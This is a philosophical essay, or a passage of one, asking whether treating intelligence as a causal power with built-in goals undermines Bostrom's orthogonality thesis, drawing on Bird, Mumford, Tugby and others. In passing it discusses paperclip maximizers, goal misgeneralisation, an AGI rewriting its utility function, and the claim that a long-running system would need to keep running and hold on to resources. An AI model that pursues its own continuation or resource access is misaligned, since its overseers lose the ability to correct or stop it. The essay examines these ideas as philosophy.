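Anyone who believes in powers also has to allow that an agent can have opposing goals, since one thing can have powers with opposite effects, as an electron does. An agent that wants paperclips might have the required desire for knowledge and an equally strong aversion to it. The desire and aversion would cancel out, and the agent would make the same choices as one that wanted only paperclips.

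If step 4 is true and knowledge is a required goal, Bostrom's AI that wants *only* to count grains of sand could not exist. If "final goal" in his thesis means everything an agent wants for its own sake, then step 4 contradicts the thesis even without premise 5. But for each agent that step 4 rules out, it allows another that gives knowledge a tiny weight and makes almost all the same choices. People who worry about the first agent would worry about the second too. So the essentialist needs premise 5 to show that the dangerous combinations are impossible.

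One way to defend premise 5 is to say that the required goal always comes first, so the agent makes paperclips only when this doesn't leave it with any less knowledge. Another is Aquinas's argument that nobody can have several ultimate ends at once. He considers the objection that things which are not opposed do not exclude one another. His answer depends on defining an ultimate end as something a person desires as a complete good that leaves nothing further to want, so nobody could have two. But a final goal in Bostrom's sense does not have to be complete, since an agent can want several things for their own sake and want more of each.

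Aquinas also describes gluttons, who make the pleasures of the belly their ultimate end. On his view they desire happiness by nature, like everyone else, and look for it in food. If a natural aim is so general that people can seek it in almost anything, it excludes much less than premise 5 requires.

### How many combinations the argument must rule out

Even with premise 5, a few impossible combinations would not refute a thesis that is qualified twice by "more or less". Stuart Armstrong goes further and says that the thesis is false if taken literally. His exceptions, much like Bostrom's, are goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complicated for an agent to work with. He sets these aside and argues that highly intelligent agents can have more or less any other goal.

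He also distinguishes two ways in which the thesis could fail for the superintelligent machines that people might build. "Incompleteness" means that no such machine could have certain goals, and "convergence" means that all such machines would have one of a small set of goals. He says that incompleteness is enough to contradict the thesis, but it would have to affect many goals because the thesis is qualified by "more or less". The essentialist doesn't have to argue for convergence.

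Armstrong thinks that anyone who denies the thesis is making extraordinary claims. If no efficient agent could have goal G, then a society that wanted to build one would fail even with vast resources and a million years to try. He concludes that we should accept the thesis until someone names such a goal and argues strongly that no efficient agent could have it. This is a reasonable demand, but the million years don't make the essentialist's claim less plausible, because nobody could make gold with atomic number 78 in that time either.

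Another question is whether the thesis covers every environment. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, distinguish two versions:

- Strong orthogonality: in any given environment, more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal.
- Weak orthogonality: for more or less any such pair, there are some environments in which the two are compatible.

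Yudkowsky's strong and weak forms are different, since he asks whether an agent with a given goal needs any special complication.

Miller and colleagues argue against strong orthogonality with cases from game theory. Suppose a machine wants Alice to cooperate and promises her a reward. Once she has cooperated, the machine gains nothing by paying, so Alice expects it to break its promise and refuses to cooperate. The machine would do better, even by its original goals, if it changed itself to dislike breaking promises and let Alice see the change. Such changes would probably depend on the machine's intelligence. Among many equally powerful rivals, machines might end up with nearly the same goals. But a machine far more powerful than everyone else does not need anyone's trust, so weak orthogonality survives. Miller and colleagues added the word "Strong" to the paper's title when they published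 it in the journal *Philosophies*.

If the essentialist is right, an intelligent machine has the required goals in every environment, with or without rivals. Her argument would therefore also refute weak orthogonality if it excluded enough goals. But she has to defend a claim about every possible intelligent agent, while Miller and colleagues need only one plausible environment in which intelligence changes an agent's goals.

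### All goals, some goals, or only a tendency

The numbered argument is one of three objections that someone might base on the nature of intelligence:

- Intelligence fixes all of an agent's final goals.
- Intelligence fixes some final goals and leaves the rest open.
- Intelligence only inclines agents towards certain final goals.

If intelligence fixed all final goals, premise 5 would be unnecessary, because no other final goals would be possible. In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor discusses a similar idea she calls the Diagonality Thesis, the view that final goals tend to converge to a point as intelligence increases. Her main criticism is that the standard theories of ideal rational choice leave open which outcomes an agent prefers. Dispositional essentialism doesn't answer this criticism, since one power seldom settles everything else about its bearer. Electrons and muons, for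 example, have the same charge but different masses.

The numbered argument requires only that intelligence fixes some goals. Taylor also thinks intelligence and goals are partly connected, but for other reasons. She argues, for instance, that agents express their goals in terms of what they think exists, and that more intelligent agents revise their ideas of what exists. Paperclips might be a natural thing to care about for a mind roughly as intelligent as ours, but much less so for one that thinks in terms of fundamental physics. This could be true even if no goal belongs to intelligence by nature.

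The claim that intelligence only inclines agents towards certain goals is the easiest to defend and the least threatening to Bostrom's thesis. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a forum post, contains a version that doesn't rely on essences. The post accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible, but predicts that selection will favor agents that value intelligence for its own sake over agents with narrow goals. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* similarly separates the very weak claim that almost any pairing of intelligence and goals is possible from claims about which pairings are likely.

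An essentialist could claim that intelligence is a power to acquire certain goals. This would be compatible with Bostrom's thesis, since a power can fail to manifest, but not with Yudkowsky's strong form of the thesis. If intelligent agents acquire a goal unless something stops them, then an agent that wants only paperclips needs an extra part to block that goal, just as a uranium pile needs boron rods to prevent a chain reaction. Yudkowsky's strong form implies that the agent needs no such part.

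## Whether intelligence is a power, in people and in machines

Every version of the objection assumes that intelligence is a power. Friend and Kimpton-Nye use the example of a medicine that makes people sleepy to point out that saying something has a power is a stronger claim than saying it is disposed to behave in a certain way. An essentialist therefore has to show more than that people and machines behave intelligently.

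### The sense in which intelligence is a disposition

In *Extended Intelligence*, Barack and Jaegle use four marks of a disposition that they take from the philosopher Jennifer McKitrick. Fragility, for example, has a characteristic outcome, which is breaking. Only certain circumstances, such as a blow, bring that outcome about. A fragile glass would break if someone struck it. People also naturally describe fragility as a disposition to break. Intelligence has the same marks, since an intelligent agent performs tasks successfully, does so when it is motivated and conditions allow, and would do so if it were motivated.

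On this account, motivation is one of the circumstances that trigger intelligence. Wanting to finish a task brings out an agent's intelligence just as a blow brings out a glass's fragility without being part of it. If that is right, intelligence is a disposition to do well at whatever an agent is motivated to do, and the motivation has to come from something other than intelligence. This fits Bostrom's view much better than the essentialist's.

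Barack and Jaegle prefer to call intelligence a disposition rather than a mechanism because different mechanisms can be equally intelligent. People's brains vary, sometimes dramatically, and artificial neural networks differ from all of them. Barack and Jaegle also argue that an agent does not have this disposition by itself. A battery, a wire and a socket together have the disposition to light a bulb, but none of them has it alone. Similarly, agents do much worse at a task outside the setting they are adapted to, so they attribute intelligence to the agent together with its context, which may include tools, language and other agents. They conclude that nobody can compare all agents' intelligence on a single scale. Bostrom's graph would then have no single axis for intelligence, but the essentialist would also have a problem, because there would be no one property for her to call a power.

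They also say that in any world where a system has a given disposition, it would respond in some way to some trigger, but that the trigger and the response can differ from world to world. A power in the strict sense always has the same manifestation. So someone can accept their case that intelligence is a disposition and still reject premise 1.

Barbara Vetter doubts that dispositions are the right model for abilities. Philosophers often assume that an ability is some sort of disposition without saying which. In *Are abilities dispositions?* (2019), she examines two answers, one from the debate about free will and one from the theory of knowledge, and argues that neither works for abilities in general. Mayr and Vetter, in *Adaptive abilities*, say that abilities, unlike mere tendencies, seem to put the agent in control. They think other philosophers have focused too much on whether people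 succeed in various possible situations and neglected how people exercise their abilities, in particular how they adapt. For example, a tennis player changes her stroke when the wind picks up, whereas a glass does not adjust the way it breaks.

Skill at planning, which is most of what Bostrom means by intelligence, looks like an ability in this sense. It could still be a power, since Mayr and Vetter treat abilities as one kind of power. But charge would then be a poor model for intelligence, because an electron has no control over what it repels, while someone who controls an ability can usually use it for more than one purpose.

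### Bird's case against powers outside physics

The account of charge that the objection copies is largely Alexander Bird's, and Bird opposes extending it to things like minds. Bird, in *Overpowering* (2016), argues that even if fundamental physical properties are powers, this does not help to explain causation, free will or how thoughts represent things. He sees no good reason to believe in what he calls macro powers, where "macro" just means non-fundamental. As Kimpton-Nye (2022), in *Pandispositionalism and the metaphysics of powers*, sets out the reasoning, Bird takes the three best arguments for powers and finds that none of them works for complex properties:

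1. Powers explain laws of nature. But the laws of chemistry and biology could not be different unless the fundamental laws were different too. Once the powers of particles explain the fundamental laws, there is nothing left for further powers to explain.
2. Powers may explain what is possible. But the powers of fundamental things already settle what is possible for the complex things they make up.
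3. Powers explain what a property is without appeal to a hidden nature. A fundamental property must apparently be a power or have a hidden nature, but the nature of a complex property may lie in its structure.

Bird illustrates the last point with aromaticity in chemistry, the property of containing a benzene ring. We can say what this property is without appealing to a hidden nature or a list of dispositions. The same is true of being pericardial, which means surrounding the heart, and of many other properties that scientists use.

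Bird can allow that all aromatic compounds necessarily share certain dispositions. He still denies that aromaticity is a power, because a compound's structure makes it aromatic and also explains those dispositions. On his definition, a property is a power only if dispositions are its essence, so a necessary connection to them is not enough. Similarly, the number seven is necessarily such that no bachelor is married, but that is not part of what it is to be seven.

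This reasoning creates a dilemma for the essentialist about intelligence. If all intelligent things share some inner structure, then intelligence is presumably that structure, and it is no more a power than aromaticity is. But if Barack and Jaegle are right about brains and artificial networks, there is no such structure, and intelligence starts to look like fragility, which Ellis and Lierse refused to count as a power because fragile things have no inner nature in common. The essentialist therefore needs something other than structure to unite intelligent things.

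In *Limitations of Power*, Bird also suggests that philosophers who apply powers to free will and similar topics confuse "power" with "disposition". Suppose someone solves a crossword because she is good at crosswords. This explanation requires only that she be disposed to solve them in the actual world. It would be just as good if people with the same skill failed at crosswords in a world with different laws of nature. Explaining intelligent behaviour therefore does not support premise 1.

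### Mumford's reply

Stephen Mumford, who with Anjum has applied powers to many of the topics Bird has in mind, defends macro powers in *Where the Real Power Lies* (2021). He points out that Bird's examples count only against the view that *all* properties are powers. To show that there are some macro powers, he needs only one case, and he offers being spherical. Anything spherical is disposed to roll straight down a slope and to leave a circular mark in soft sand. A soap bubble still has the disposition to roll, even though its stickiness prevents it from rolling. A soft ball may collapse when someone lets go of it, but it then loses the disposition along with its shape. Mumford finds it absurd that something could have the geometry of a sphere and leave a square mark in the sand.

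He also says that a whole can have powers that arise from the interaction of its parts but are not guaranteed by them. If so, the facts of physics do not determine everything else, and Bird's first two points fail. This may be true of living things, but it is hard to apply to a trained neural network. A computer calculates the network's output from its parameters and its input, so the parts seem to determine everything the network is disposed to do.

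Mumford's argument about agency comes closest to premise 1. If willing to raise an arm could just as well raise a leg, he says, nobody would be an agent. On a Humean view, decisions regularly come before movements but do not produce them, and nothing guarantees that the next decision will lead to the right movement. So he thinks agents need real powers. He admits that nothing empirical could show that a person has these powers rather than just regular dispositions. If that is true of people, no test could show that a machine has them either.

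If Mumford is right, the powers he describes connect an intention with the intended action. Someone who intends to make paperclips needs them as much as someone who intends to feed the hungry. An essentialist can therefore use his argument to support the claim that an intelligent agent has powers, but it does not support premise 3, that the directedness of intelligence includes certain final goals.

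Kimpton-Nye, in *Debating Powers*, thinks that Mumford and Bird are talking past each other. Mumford argues that spheres have the same dispositions in every possible world. Bird can agree and still say that being spherical is not a power, because to be a sphere is to have every point on the surface at the same distance from the centre, and this definition mentions no dispositions. Kimpton-Nye thinks they actually disagree about what a power is. For Mumford, the most important thing about a power is that it produces its manifestation, even if someone can state its nature without mentioning dispositions. Bird thinks that a power's nature can't be stated without mentioning dispositions, and he leaves production out of his definition.

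Kimpton-Nye explores the variant on which a power is a quality that gives its bearer certain dispositions. In the 2022 paper, Kimpton-Nye argues that if this variant is true, then all real properties are powers, including aromaticity. Intelligence would then be a power as long as it is a real property. But this gives little support to the essentialist's objection, because surrounding the heart would be a power too, and no one expects that property to bring final goals with it.

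The objection to the orthogonality thesis does not depend on who is right about the word "power". According to step 4, nothing could be intelligent without certain goals. For that, it is enough that intelligence brings certain dispositions in every possible world, whether or not they are its essence. So the essentialist could give up Bird's definition and treat intelligence the way Mumford treats being spherical. She would then have to explain why intelligence brings certain goals, as Mumford can explain why a sphere should roll. Bostrom's definition of intelligence makes it easy to see why an intelligent agent should be good at finding plans that work, but much harder to see why it should want any particular thing.

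### Whether a theory of mind needs powers

Some philosophers arrive at powers through the theory of mind rather than physics. In *Must Functionalists Be Aristotelians?*, Koons and Pruss discuss functionalism, the theory that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role among a system's inputs, other states and behaviour. Pain, for example, might be the state that injury causes and that makes people cry out and pull away. A functionalist has to say what it means for one state to lead to another, and Koons and Pruss argue that the simple answers fail.

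In elementary logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false. If functionalists use "if" in that sense, the Moon has a mind, because it never receives the relevant inputs and so never breaks the rules. Talking about what a system *would* do seems better, but it faces a counterexample: a person wearing a bomb that will explode if a certain input reaches her while she is in a certain state. This never happens, and she thinks normally, yet it is false that she would go on to the next thought if it did. The functionalist might say that the bomb is not part of her, but a fatal disease inside her body could have the same effect.

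So a functionalist, they say, has to describe what a mind is *supposed* to do. They consider three accounts of this:

- Makers and users decide it. A hammer is supposed to drive in nails because people intend it to. This cannot be true of all minds, because every mind would then need an earlier mind to make it.
- Evolution decides it. On Ruth Millikan's theory, a feature is supposed to do whatever helped the feature's bearers to survive and spread in the past.
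- A thing's own nature decides it, because the nature includes powers to produce certain outcomes in certain conditions. Koons and Pruss call this account Aristotelian.

They reject the evolutionary account partly because of an imaginary animal called Sim, the first to have the brain structures responsible for consciousness. Sim's structures have not yet helped any animal to survive, so on Millikan's theory they have no function. The evolutionary account therefore implies that Sim is not conscious, although its offspring, with the same structures and much the same behaviour, would be.

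In another of their stories, something transports every animal on Earth, just before it dies, to a distant region that cannot affect Earth. If the animals die there, natural selection continues. If aliens in that region rescue them all and let them live and breed for ever, there is no selection, and on the evolutionary account no animal on Earth has a mind. Yet Earth is exactly the same in both cases. This story is far-fetched, but the case of Sim is not, since every new capacity has a first bearer.

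Koons and Pruss conclude that functionalists need Aristotelian powers. They make a strong case against defining minds by what would happen under given conditions. Their positive conclusion is less secure because it depends on functionalism being true and on there being no fourth account, and they admit that one could leave the idea of normal functioning unanalysed.

An essentialist who accepts the conclusion can say that the mind has powers, but not yet the powers her objection to the orthogonality thesis needs. One of their examples is a mental subsystem that takes in beliefs and desires and sends out signals that move the body. Its power is to act on the desires it receives, and it could receive a desire for paperclips.

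Powers of this kind can also malfunction. Koons and Pruss say that the part of the brain that processes shapes keeps that function even if an injury prevents it from ever working properly. If intelligence were supposed to bring concern for others in this sense, an intelligent agent could still lack that concern. The essentialist could call such an agent defective, but if the defect did not affect its planning, the agent would be no less intelligent in Bostrom's sense and no less dangerous.

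### Powers that come from natural selection

Two years after *Overpowering*, in *Fundamental Powers, Evolved Powers, and Mental Powers*, Bird (2018) is still sceptical about the usual arguments for non-fundamental powers but defends one class of them, properties that owe their existence and nature to natural selection. These include the functional properties of organisms and, Bird says, may include mental properties too.

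This is the sort of thing the essentialist was missing, because a shared function can unite things with no shared structure. Octopuses and humans, for example, evolved their eyes separately. In a human eye the nerve fibres run in front of the cells that detect light, and in an octopus eye they run behind them. Both are eyes because both are for seeing, and they exist because seeing was useful. Perhaps intelligent animals share a function in the same way, even if their brains are very different.

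But if selection gives a capacity its nature, that nature depends on what selection favoured, which varies between lineages. Humans evolved in groups, so selection may have favoured people who cared about others. Octopuses also solve problems, but they live mostly alone, and their skill owes little to caring about anyone. So concern for others could be part of the nature of human intelligence without being part of the nature of intelligence in general. An essentialist could reply that octopuses are not intelligent in the relevant sense, but then her definition of "intelligence" includes human social feeling, while Bostrom's thesis is about prediction and planning.

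Alternatively, intelligence might be a single property that has evolved several times. Its nature could then include only what selection favoured every time. All eyes are for seeing, and although octopuses use theirs to look for crabs, looking for crabs is not part of what it is to be an eye. By the same reasoning, the nature of intelligence would include solving problems but not the particular goals for which each species solves them.

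Natural selection favours survival and reproduction in every species. Snails have shells because shells help them survive and reproduce, but a shell has no goals, so an argument from what selection favours to what an intelligent agent wants needs another step.

### Trained machines

Natural selection did not produce AI systems, so Bird's exception covers them only if something else, most obviously training or the purposes of designers, can play the role of selection. Vetter replied to Bird in a companion paper, *Evolved Powers, Artefact Powers, and Dispositional Explanations* (an artefact is anything people make). Mumford thinks the reply deals adequately with Bird's arguments, and Kimpton-Nye treats the two papers as a single exchange in *Episode 2* of the podcast *Condensed Matter*.

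The fact that people build machines is not a good reason to deny that machines have powers. Giannotti, in *Is There a Metaphysically Robust Distinction Between Natural and Artificial Dispositions?*, considers eight ways to draw such a distinction and argues that none succeeds. One is that natural dispositions depend only on the thing that has them. An office lock's disposition to open for your card seems to depend on something else too, because an identical lock with a different list of cards would stay shut. Giannotti answers that the disposition belongs to the whole system of lock, door and list. Similarly, if an AI model relies on a database or a search tool, some dispositions could belong to the system that includes both the model and the tool. The chapter also sets aside the everyday idea that artificial dispositions are those that involve design, partly because a god might have designed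 electrons.

Giannotti concludes that if natural dispositions are real properties, artificial ones are too. This removes the reply to the essentialist that talk of natures does not apply to machines. But it does not show that a machine's intelligence is a power in Bird's sense, because the conclusion is conditional and Bird doubts that most complex natural dispositions are powers.

Training resembles natural selection in some ways. Developers usually start with a neural network with random parameters. They measure how badly it does on a set of examples, change the parameters slightly so that it does better, and repeat this an enormous number of times. The trained network has its abilities because those abilities improved its score. But there need not be a population in which some networks leave more copies than others. In Koons and Pruss's version of Millikan's definition, a function requires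 a reproductive family in which some members have a feature and others lack it. On that definition, a newly trained network's abilities have no function. If the developers liked the network and copied it, the copies' abilities might have one. This is the problem of Sim again, and it is harder to accept here because a copy has exactly the same parameters as the original.

Suppose a looser definition lets training count. The nature of a network's capacities then depends on what its developers chose to reward. They can train networks of the same design to win at Go, to predict the next word of a text, or to run a simulated paperclip factory, and a capacity that came from the factory training would have paperclips in its nature. Each capacity would have its aims essentially, so no agent could change its aims and keep the same capacity. But there would be a possible capacity for nearly every aim,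 with about as much planning skill in each case, and Bostrom's thesis requires no more than that.

A trained system's aims may not even match its training. Willem Fourie's *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* describes research on goal misgeneralisation, in which a system stays competent but pursues a goal other than the one its training rewarded. If that can happen, a system's history does not determine its aims, let alone make them part of its essence.

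Fourie reaches a similar view of machines from Aristotle, who thought that natural things have a source of change within themselves, which is why an acorn grows into an oak. A wooden bed can burn because it is wood, not because it is a bed, and people give it the purpose of being slept on. Fourie says that AI systems are like the bed. Silicon conducts electricity by its nature, but serving users or maximising a reward is an end that comes from design, training and deployment. People can also impose ends at several levels. Chips make up computers, computers run models, companies build services on the models, and institutions use the services. The ends at these levels can conflict, so a system may have no single end, let alone one that comes from its intelligence.

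On this view, some goals are still necessary, but only given others. A system that has to pursue an end for months will need to keep running and keep its access to resources, whatever that end is. These goals are instrumental, so Fourie's position gives the essentialist no required final goal.

She could answer Fourie that a machine's aims need not come from its makers. A bed gets its purpose from people, but it can bear weight whatever they made it for. Similarly, if a machine's parts are organized in a way that makes it intelligent, that organization might bring an aim with it, even one its makers never intended. Fourie's account of beds doesn't rule this out, and Fourie accepts that AI systems can have complicated internal dynamics and even modify themselves. But this reply would need an aim that follows from every organization that makes something intelligent. If brains, octopus nervous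 systems and artificial networks have as little structure in common as they seem to, the aim would have to follow from prediction and planning themselves.

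## Whether being directed at an outcome amounts to having a goal

Salt is directed at dissolving, even if it never gets wet, but nobody thinks that salt wants to dissolve. If intelligence is a power, it must be directed at something too, and in premise 3 the essentialist claims that this directedness includes final goals. So she has to explain how being directed at an outcome can amount to having a goal, without implying that salt has goals as well.

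*Finality revived* (Oderberg 2017) explains why being directed at an outcome seems so different from having a goal. When someone wants a drink, her desire is directed at a drink at least partly because she has the concept of a drink, can represent one and is conscious. Salt has none of these. Yet something must make its solubility a power to dissolve rather than to burn, and philosophers who believe in powers disagree about what.

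### What salt's directedness consists in

Philosophers call the way thoughts are about things "intentionality". Franz Brentano, in the nineteenth century, took it to be the mark of the mental, but U. T. Place and George Molnar noticed that powers resemble thoughts. A child can think about the Tooth Fairy although it doesn't exist, and salt can be soluble although it never dissolves. Molnar concluded that powers have a physical kind of intentionality, found even in electrons, that involves neither consciousness nor representation.

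The resemblance between powers and thoughts is limited. Someone can believe that George Orwell wrote *1984* without believing that Eric Blair did, although Orwell was Blair, and Place accepted that powers have nothing like this. Molnar pointed out that thoughts can be indeterminate, as when you think of a glass as somewhere on the bar but not in any particular spot, and compared this to an electron whose landing point is a matter of chance. As Bird objected, the cases differ because the thinker has left out a detail, whereas nothing has yet settled where the electron will land.

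Even if Molnar were right, powers would be no closer to having goals. You can have a belief about Paris without wanting anything to do with it. In *Teleology* (2024), Tugby agrees with Anna Marmodoro that intentionality is not dynamic in the way powers are. Once triggered, a power works to bring about its outcome, but merely being about something does not involve working to bring anything about. So Molnar's comparison of powers with intentionality leaves out the feature of powers that most resembles the pursuit of a goal.

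In Bird's own account, a power's directedness is a relation between properties. Solubility, for example, is related to being in water and to dissolving. Such relations connect properties in a network, like stations on a railway map. Bird does not compare powers to minds, and he says explicitly that he would not ascribe striving to dispositions.

If directedness is a relation, it seems to need something at both ends, which is a problem if no salt ever dissolves. David Armstrong complained that a power would then point to a thing that does not exist. Tugby, who also favours a relational view, answers that solubility is related to dissolving as a *type*, not to any particular episode of it. He is a Platonist, so he thinks that types exist even if nothing ever exemplifies them. Oderberg replies that this explains nothing, because the Platonist can identify the relation only by calling it directedness.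 Giannini (2020), in *Powers for Dispositionalism*, rejects both the Platonic answer and physical intentionality. He suggests that outcomes that never happen are things that have no place in space or time but could have had one. Whichever answer is right, it will apply to salt as much as to any agent, so it won't show that intelligence has aims.

The essentialist may prefer the vocabulary of Kroll's *Teleological Dispositions* (2017), where he says that every disposition is directed at an *end*. On his account, a vase that melts in a furnace without ever breaking can still have been disposed to break when struck, and this disposition consists only in being in a state directed at the end that it breaks when struck. Once something triggers a disposition, either the outcome follows at once or a process directed at it begins, and that process leads to the outcome unless something interrupts it.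 Poison, for example, damages the organs over several hours and kills unless someone gives an antidote.

Kroll doesn't define being directed at an end in simpler terms. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman complain that the idea is no clearer than that of a disposition, which it was supposed to explain. McKitrick also criticises the account in *Indirect Directness*. Tugby takes her comments to suggest that Kroll needs Platonic types too, since he refers to types of events that may never happen. But the larger problem for the essentialist is that Kroll applies the word "end" to vases and salt. He doesn't call these ends goals, and if having an end in his sense were enough to have a goal, a vase would have a goal.

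Oderberg revives the "final causes" of Aristotle and his medieval followers. He explains a power's end as a combination of limits and freedom, which he calls "specific indifference". Salt's solubility is specific because salt in water dissolves and never grows leaves or turns into gold. It is indifferent because salt dissolves equally well in a glass or a bucket, today or tomorrow. Oderberg says that salt's end is simply part of its nature, and that it distorts Aristotle to think salt therefore tries to dissolve.

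This account treats thinking and dissolving alike in one respect, since Oderberg believes that mental and physical powers both have ends. But the difference he finds between them doesn't help the essentialist. The natures of salt and water settle exactly how salt dissolves, and leave open only circumstances such as the time and place. Someone thinking about birds, by contrast, can think about how they fly or how they breed. Oderberg concludes that a thinker's essence doesn't "lock down" what she thinks, apart from general limits such as having to make sense. An essentialist could reply that a thinker may be free to think about anything without being free to *want* anything. The essentialist would then need a separate argument about wanting, which the general theory of ends doesn't provide.

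### Goals without minds

None of these accounts finds a goal in a power as simple as solubility. Tugby thinks that goals appear only in complicated systems. Some of them have no minds, or at least don't seem to need one. A thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature when the weather changes, and a homing missile turns when its target turns. From the 1940s, theorists including Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Ernest Nagel tried to say what such machines have in common with animals, without mentioning purposes or intentions. Their theory depends on two features:

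- **Plasticity.** A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it can reach the outcome from different starting points or by different routes.
- **Persistence.** A system is persistent with respect to an outcome if, when something disturbs it within a certain range, it compensates and stays on course.

*The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby 2024) uses the example of a falcon. The falcon's behaviour is plastic because it will make its way to nearby prey from anywhere in a field, and persistent because it changes its flight if the prey runs.

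Nagel gave a more exact definition, and one of his examples is the amount of water in human blood. Let G be the state in which the amount is normal. Extra water entering the blood would take the body out of G if nothing else in the body changed. But the kidneys, muscles and skin change what they are doing, and the body returns to G. In general, a system is directed at G if its parts respond in this way to changes that would otherwise take it out of G. The wider the range of changes it can make up for, the more strongly it is directed at G, so this kind of goal-directedness comes in degrees.

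A ball in a bowl returns to the bottom when nudged, but most people would say it has no goal. Nagel tried to exclude the ball by requiring that the relevant parts of a system be able to vary independently. A steam engine's governor, a device with spinning arms, controls how much steam gets in. If you disconnect it, the engine and the arms can each run at any speed. The forces on the ball can't vary independently, because the laws of motion fix them together. Rosenblueth and his colleagues instead required feedback, in which some of a system's output returns to it as input, as when a thermostat responds to heat it caused. Tugby leaves open whether to adopt such a condition or accept that the ball has a goal to a very small degree.

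### The goal that is never reached

This theory identifies a system's goal by what the system achieves, so it has trouble with failure. A missile that chases a decoy and misses its target still had the goal of destroying that target. Israel Scheffler gives the example of a cat crouching at a mousehole from which nothing comes out. If the cat had caught a mouse, we could say that this was its goal. Since it caught nothing, its behavior fits equally well with wanting to catch a bird. We can't reply that the cat intends to catch a mouse, because intention is one of the notions the theory was meant to avoid.

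Tugby shows that trying to repair the account with facts about what would have happened runs into the same difficulties as defining a disposition by what its bearer would do. On the repaired account, the cat's goal is to catch a mouse if and only if it would have chased and caught a mouse had one come out. The table compares the difficulties for goals and dispositions.

| Difficulty | With a disposition | With a goal |
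|---|---|---|
| Fink: the trigger also takes the disposition away | A wire is live, but a device cuts the power the moment a conductor touches it | When the mouse appears, the cat's owner offers it salmon, and the cat no longer wants the mouse |
| Antidote: the disposition remains, but something blocks the outcome | A poison is deadly, but the person who swallows it takes the antidote | A hawk tries to kill, but strange shadows confuse it and it only wounds its prey |
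| Mimicker: the outcome would occur without the disposition | A styrofoam dish isn't fragile, but someone who hates the noise it makes would tear it apart if anyone struck it | The cat would go for a bowl of cream if one appeared, but it isn't crouching there for cream |

David Lewis proposed dealing with finks by asking what would happen if the thing kept the inner feature responsible for its disposition. The wire would then stay live and conduct. Similarly, the salmon no longer matters once we ask what the cat would do if its psychological state stayed the same for long enough. But Lewis's proposal does not help with the antidote or the shadows, because an antidote works without changing the poison and the shadows work without changing the hawk.

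Adding "if nothing got in the way" does not fix the definition, because nobody could list everything that might get in the way. If we instead define an obstacle as whatever stops the cat from catching the mouse, the definition implies only that the cat would catch the mouse unless something stopped it, which is true whatever the cat's goal is. Kroll raises the same problem for definitions that mention normal conditions. Most people would explain why poison would normally kill by saying that it is disposed to, so we already need to know the disposition to know which conditions are normal.

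Manley and Wasserman avoid such clauses. On their view, something has a disposition if it would produce the outcome in a suitable proportion of the cases where the trigger occurs. This allows for the occasional antidote, but it doesn't obviously help with the cat. The cat would chase a mouse in most cases where a mouse came out and go for cream in most cases where cream appeared, so the proportions don't settle which one it is crouching for.

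Tugby doesn't claim to have proved that no definition of this kind could work. But there must be a reason why the cat would chase a mouse, and even a successful definition would not supply it. The natural explanation is that the cat has the goal of catching one. If the goal explains what the cat would do, it can't consist in what the cat would do.

### Goals as powers of complex systems

Tugby proposes that having a goal is itself a power. He accepts Kroll's view that every power is directed at an end, but reserves the word "goal" for the ends of powers that are plastic and persistent. A marble is disposed to roll, but it doesn't steer back if you push it off course, so rolling is not its goal. A homing missile does steer back, and its goal is whatever outcome this power is for, even when the missile is in storage or misses.

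On this view, a system can fail to reach its goal just as salt can be soluble without ever dissolving. The cat has a power directed at catching a mouse whether or not a mouse appears. This power also explains what the cat would do, because powers support claims about what would happen, though having a power isn't just a matter of those claims being true. The theory requires complex systems to have powers, and Bird doubts that they do. Tugby answers that we should accept higher-level properties when they help explain things, as properties in biology and psychology do.

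Tugby's account is the essentialist's best way to get from directedness to goals. It identifies what a cat has and salt lacks, without requiring the cat to have a special kind of mind. But it establishes a weaker kind of goal than she needs. A healthy human body keeps itself at about 37°C in hot and cold weather, so on Tugby's account this is a goal of the system that regulates heat. Someone who has never heard of body temperature has such a system, but doesn't pursue 37°C for its own sake. So even if intelligence has a goal in Tugby's sense, the essentialist would need a further argument to show that it is a final goal of the intelligent agent.

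The boundary between ends and goals is also vague, since plasticity and persistence come in degrees. Tugby is inclined to require little of either for something to have a goal. This does little harm to a theory of thermostats and kidneys, but it lets more things count as having goals, which makes it less significant that intelligence has one.

Tugby admits that impossible goals remain a difficulty. In Douglas Ehring's example, a man called Smith is trying to accelerate a spaceship past the speed of light. Smith seems to have a goal, but it is hard to believe that he has a power to do what the laws of nature forbid. Vetter denies that there are powers for impossible outcomes, while Carrie Jenkins and Daniel Nolan accept them. Platonism gives Tugby a possible answer. If the property of travelling faster than light exists as a type, even though nothing in our world could have it, then Smith's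 behaviour can be directed at it. Similarly, a car might have a power to move in a certain way on a frictionless surface.

But Tugby doubts that there are types for what is logically impossible. Suppose a mathematician spends years trying to prove a conjecture that is necessarily false. If the mathematician really has a goal, Tugby says, we may have to accept that some goals involve no corresponding power.

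Impossible goals are a problem for the essentialist but not for the orthogonality thesis, since Yudkowsky's version covers only goals that some feasible method could achieve. Tugby considers dealing with Smith and the mathematician by saying that his theory covers only goals that don't involve intentions, and that people who intend things have goals in a different way. He dislikes this because it splits goal-directedness into two unrelated kinds. But if it is right, a person who intends to make paperclips also has her goal in this different way, even though paperclips are possible. An argument about powers would then not apply to the goals of thinking agents, which are the goals the orthogonality thesis is about.

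### Bird's objections

In *Teleology*, a review of Tugby's book, Bird (2025) praises the book but doubts its main proposal. Bird points out that categorical properties and laws of nature could explain whatever powers explain in the actual world just as well. The two views disagree only about other possible worlds, and Bird finds nothing about those in Tugby's discussion of goals. So someone like Armstrong can accept nearly all of it and add that the cat's power is some categorical properties plus the laws. Bird also asks whether laws would then count as directed at ends, since Armstrong's laws lead from one property to another, much as powers do.

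Tugby could reply that there are other reasons to believe in powers, such as the difficulty of knowing about hidden natures. In the book he says he is only trying to show that powers are useful for understanding goals, not to prove that they exist. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it means the examples of the cat and the missile give little additional support to powers.

The essentialist's position is more at risk here than Tugby's. She claims, against the orthogonality thesis, that no possible agent could have the intelligence without the aims, so her claim must hold in every possible world. If laws could play the role that Tugby gives to powers, even a perfect match between intelligence and certain aims in the actual world might result from our laws, and intelligent agents under different laws might lack those aims.

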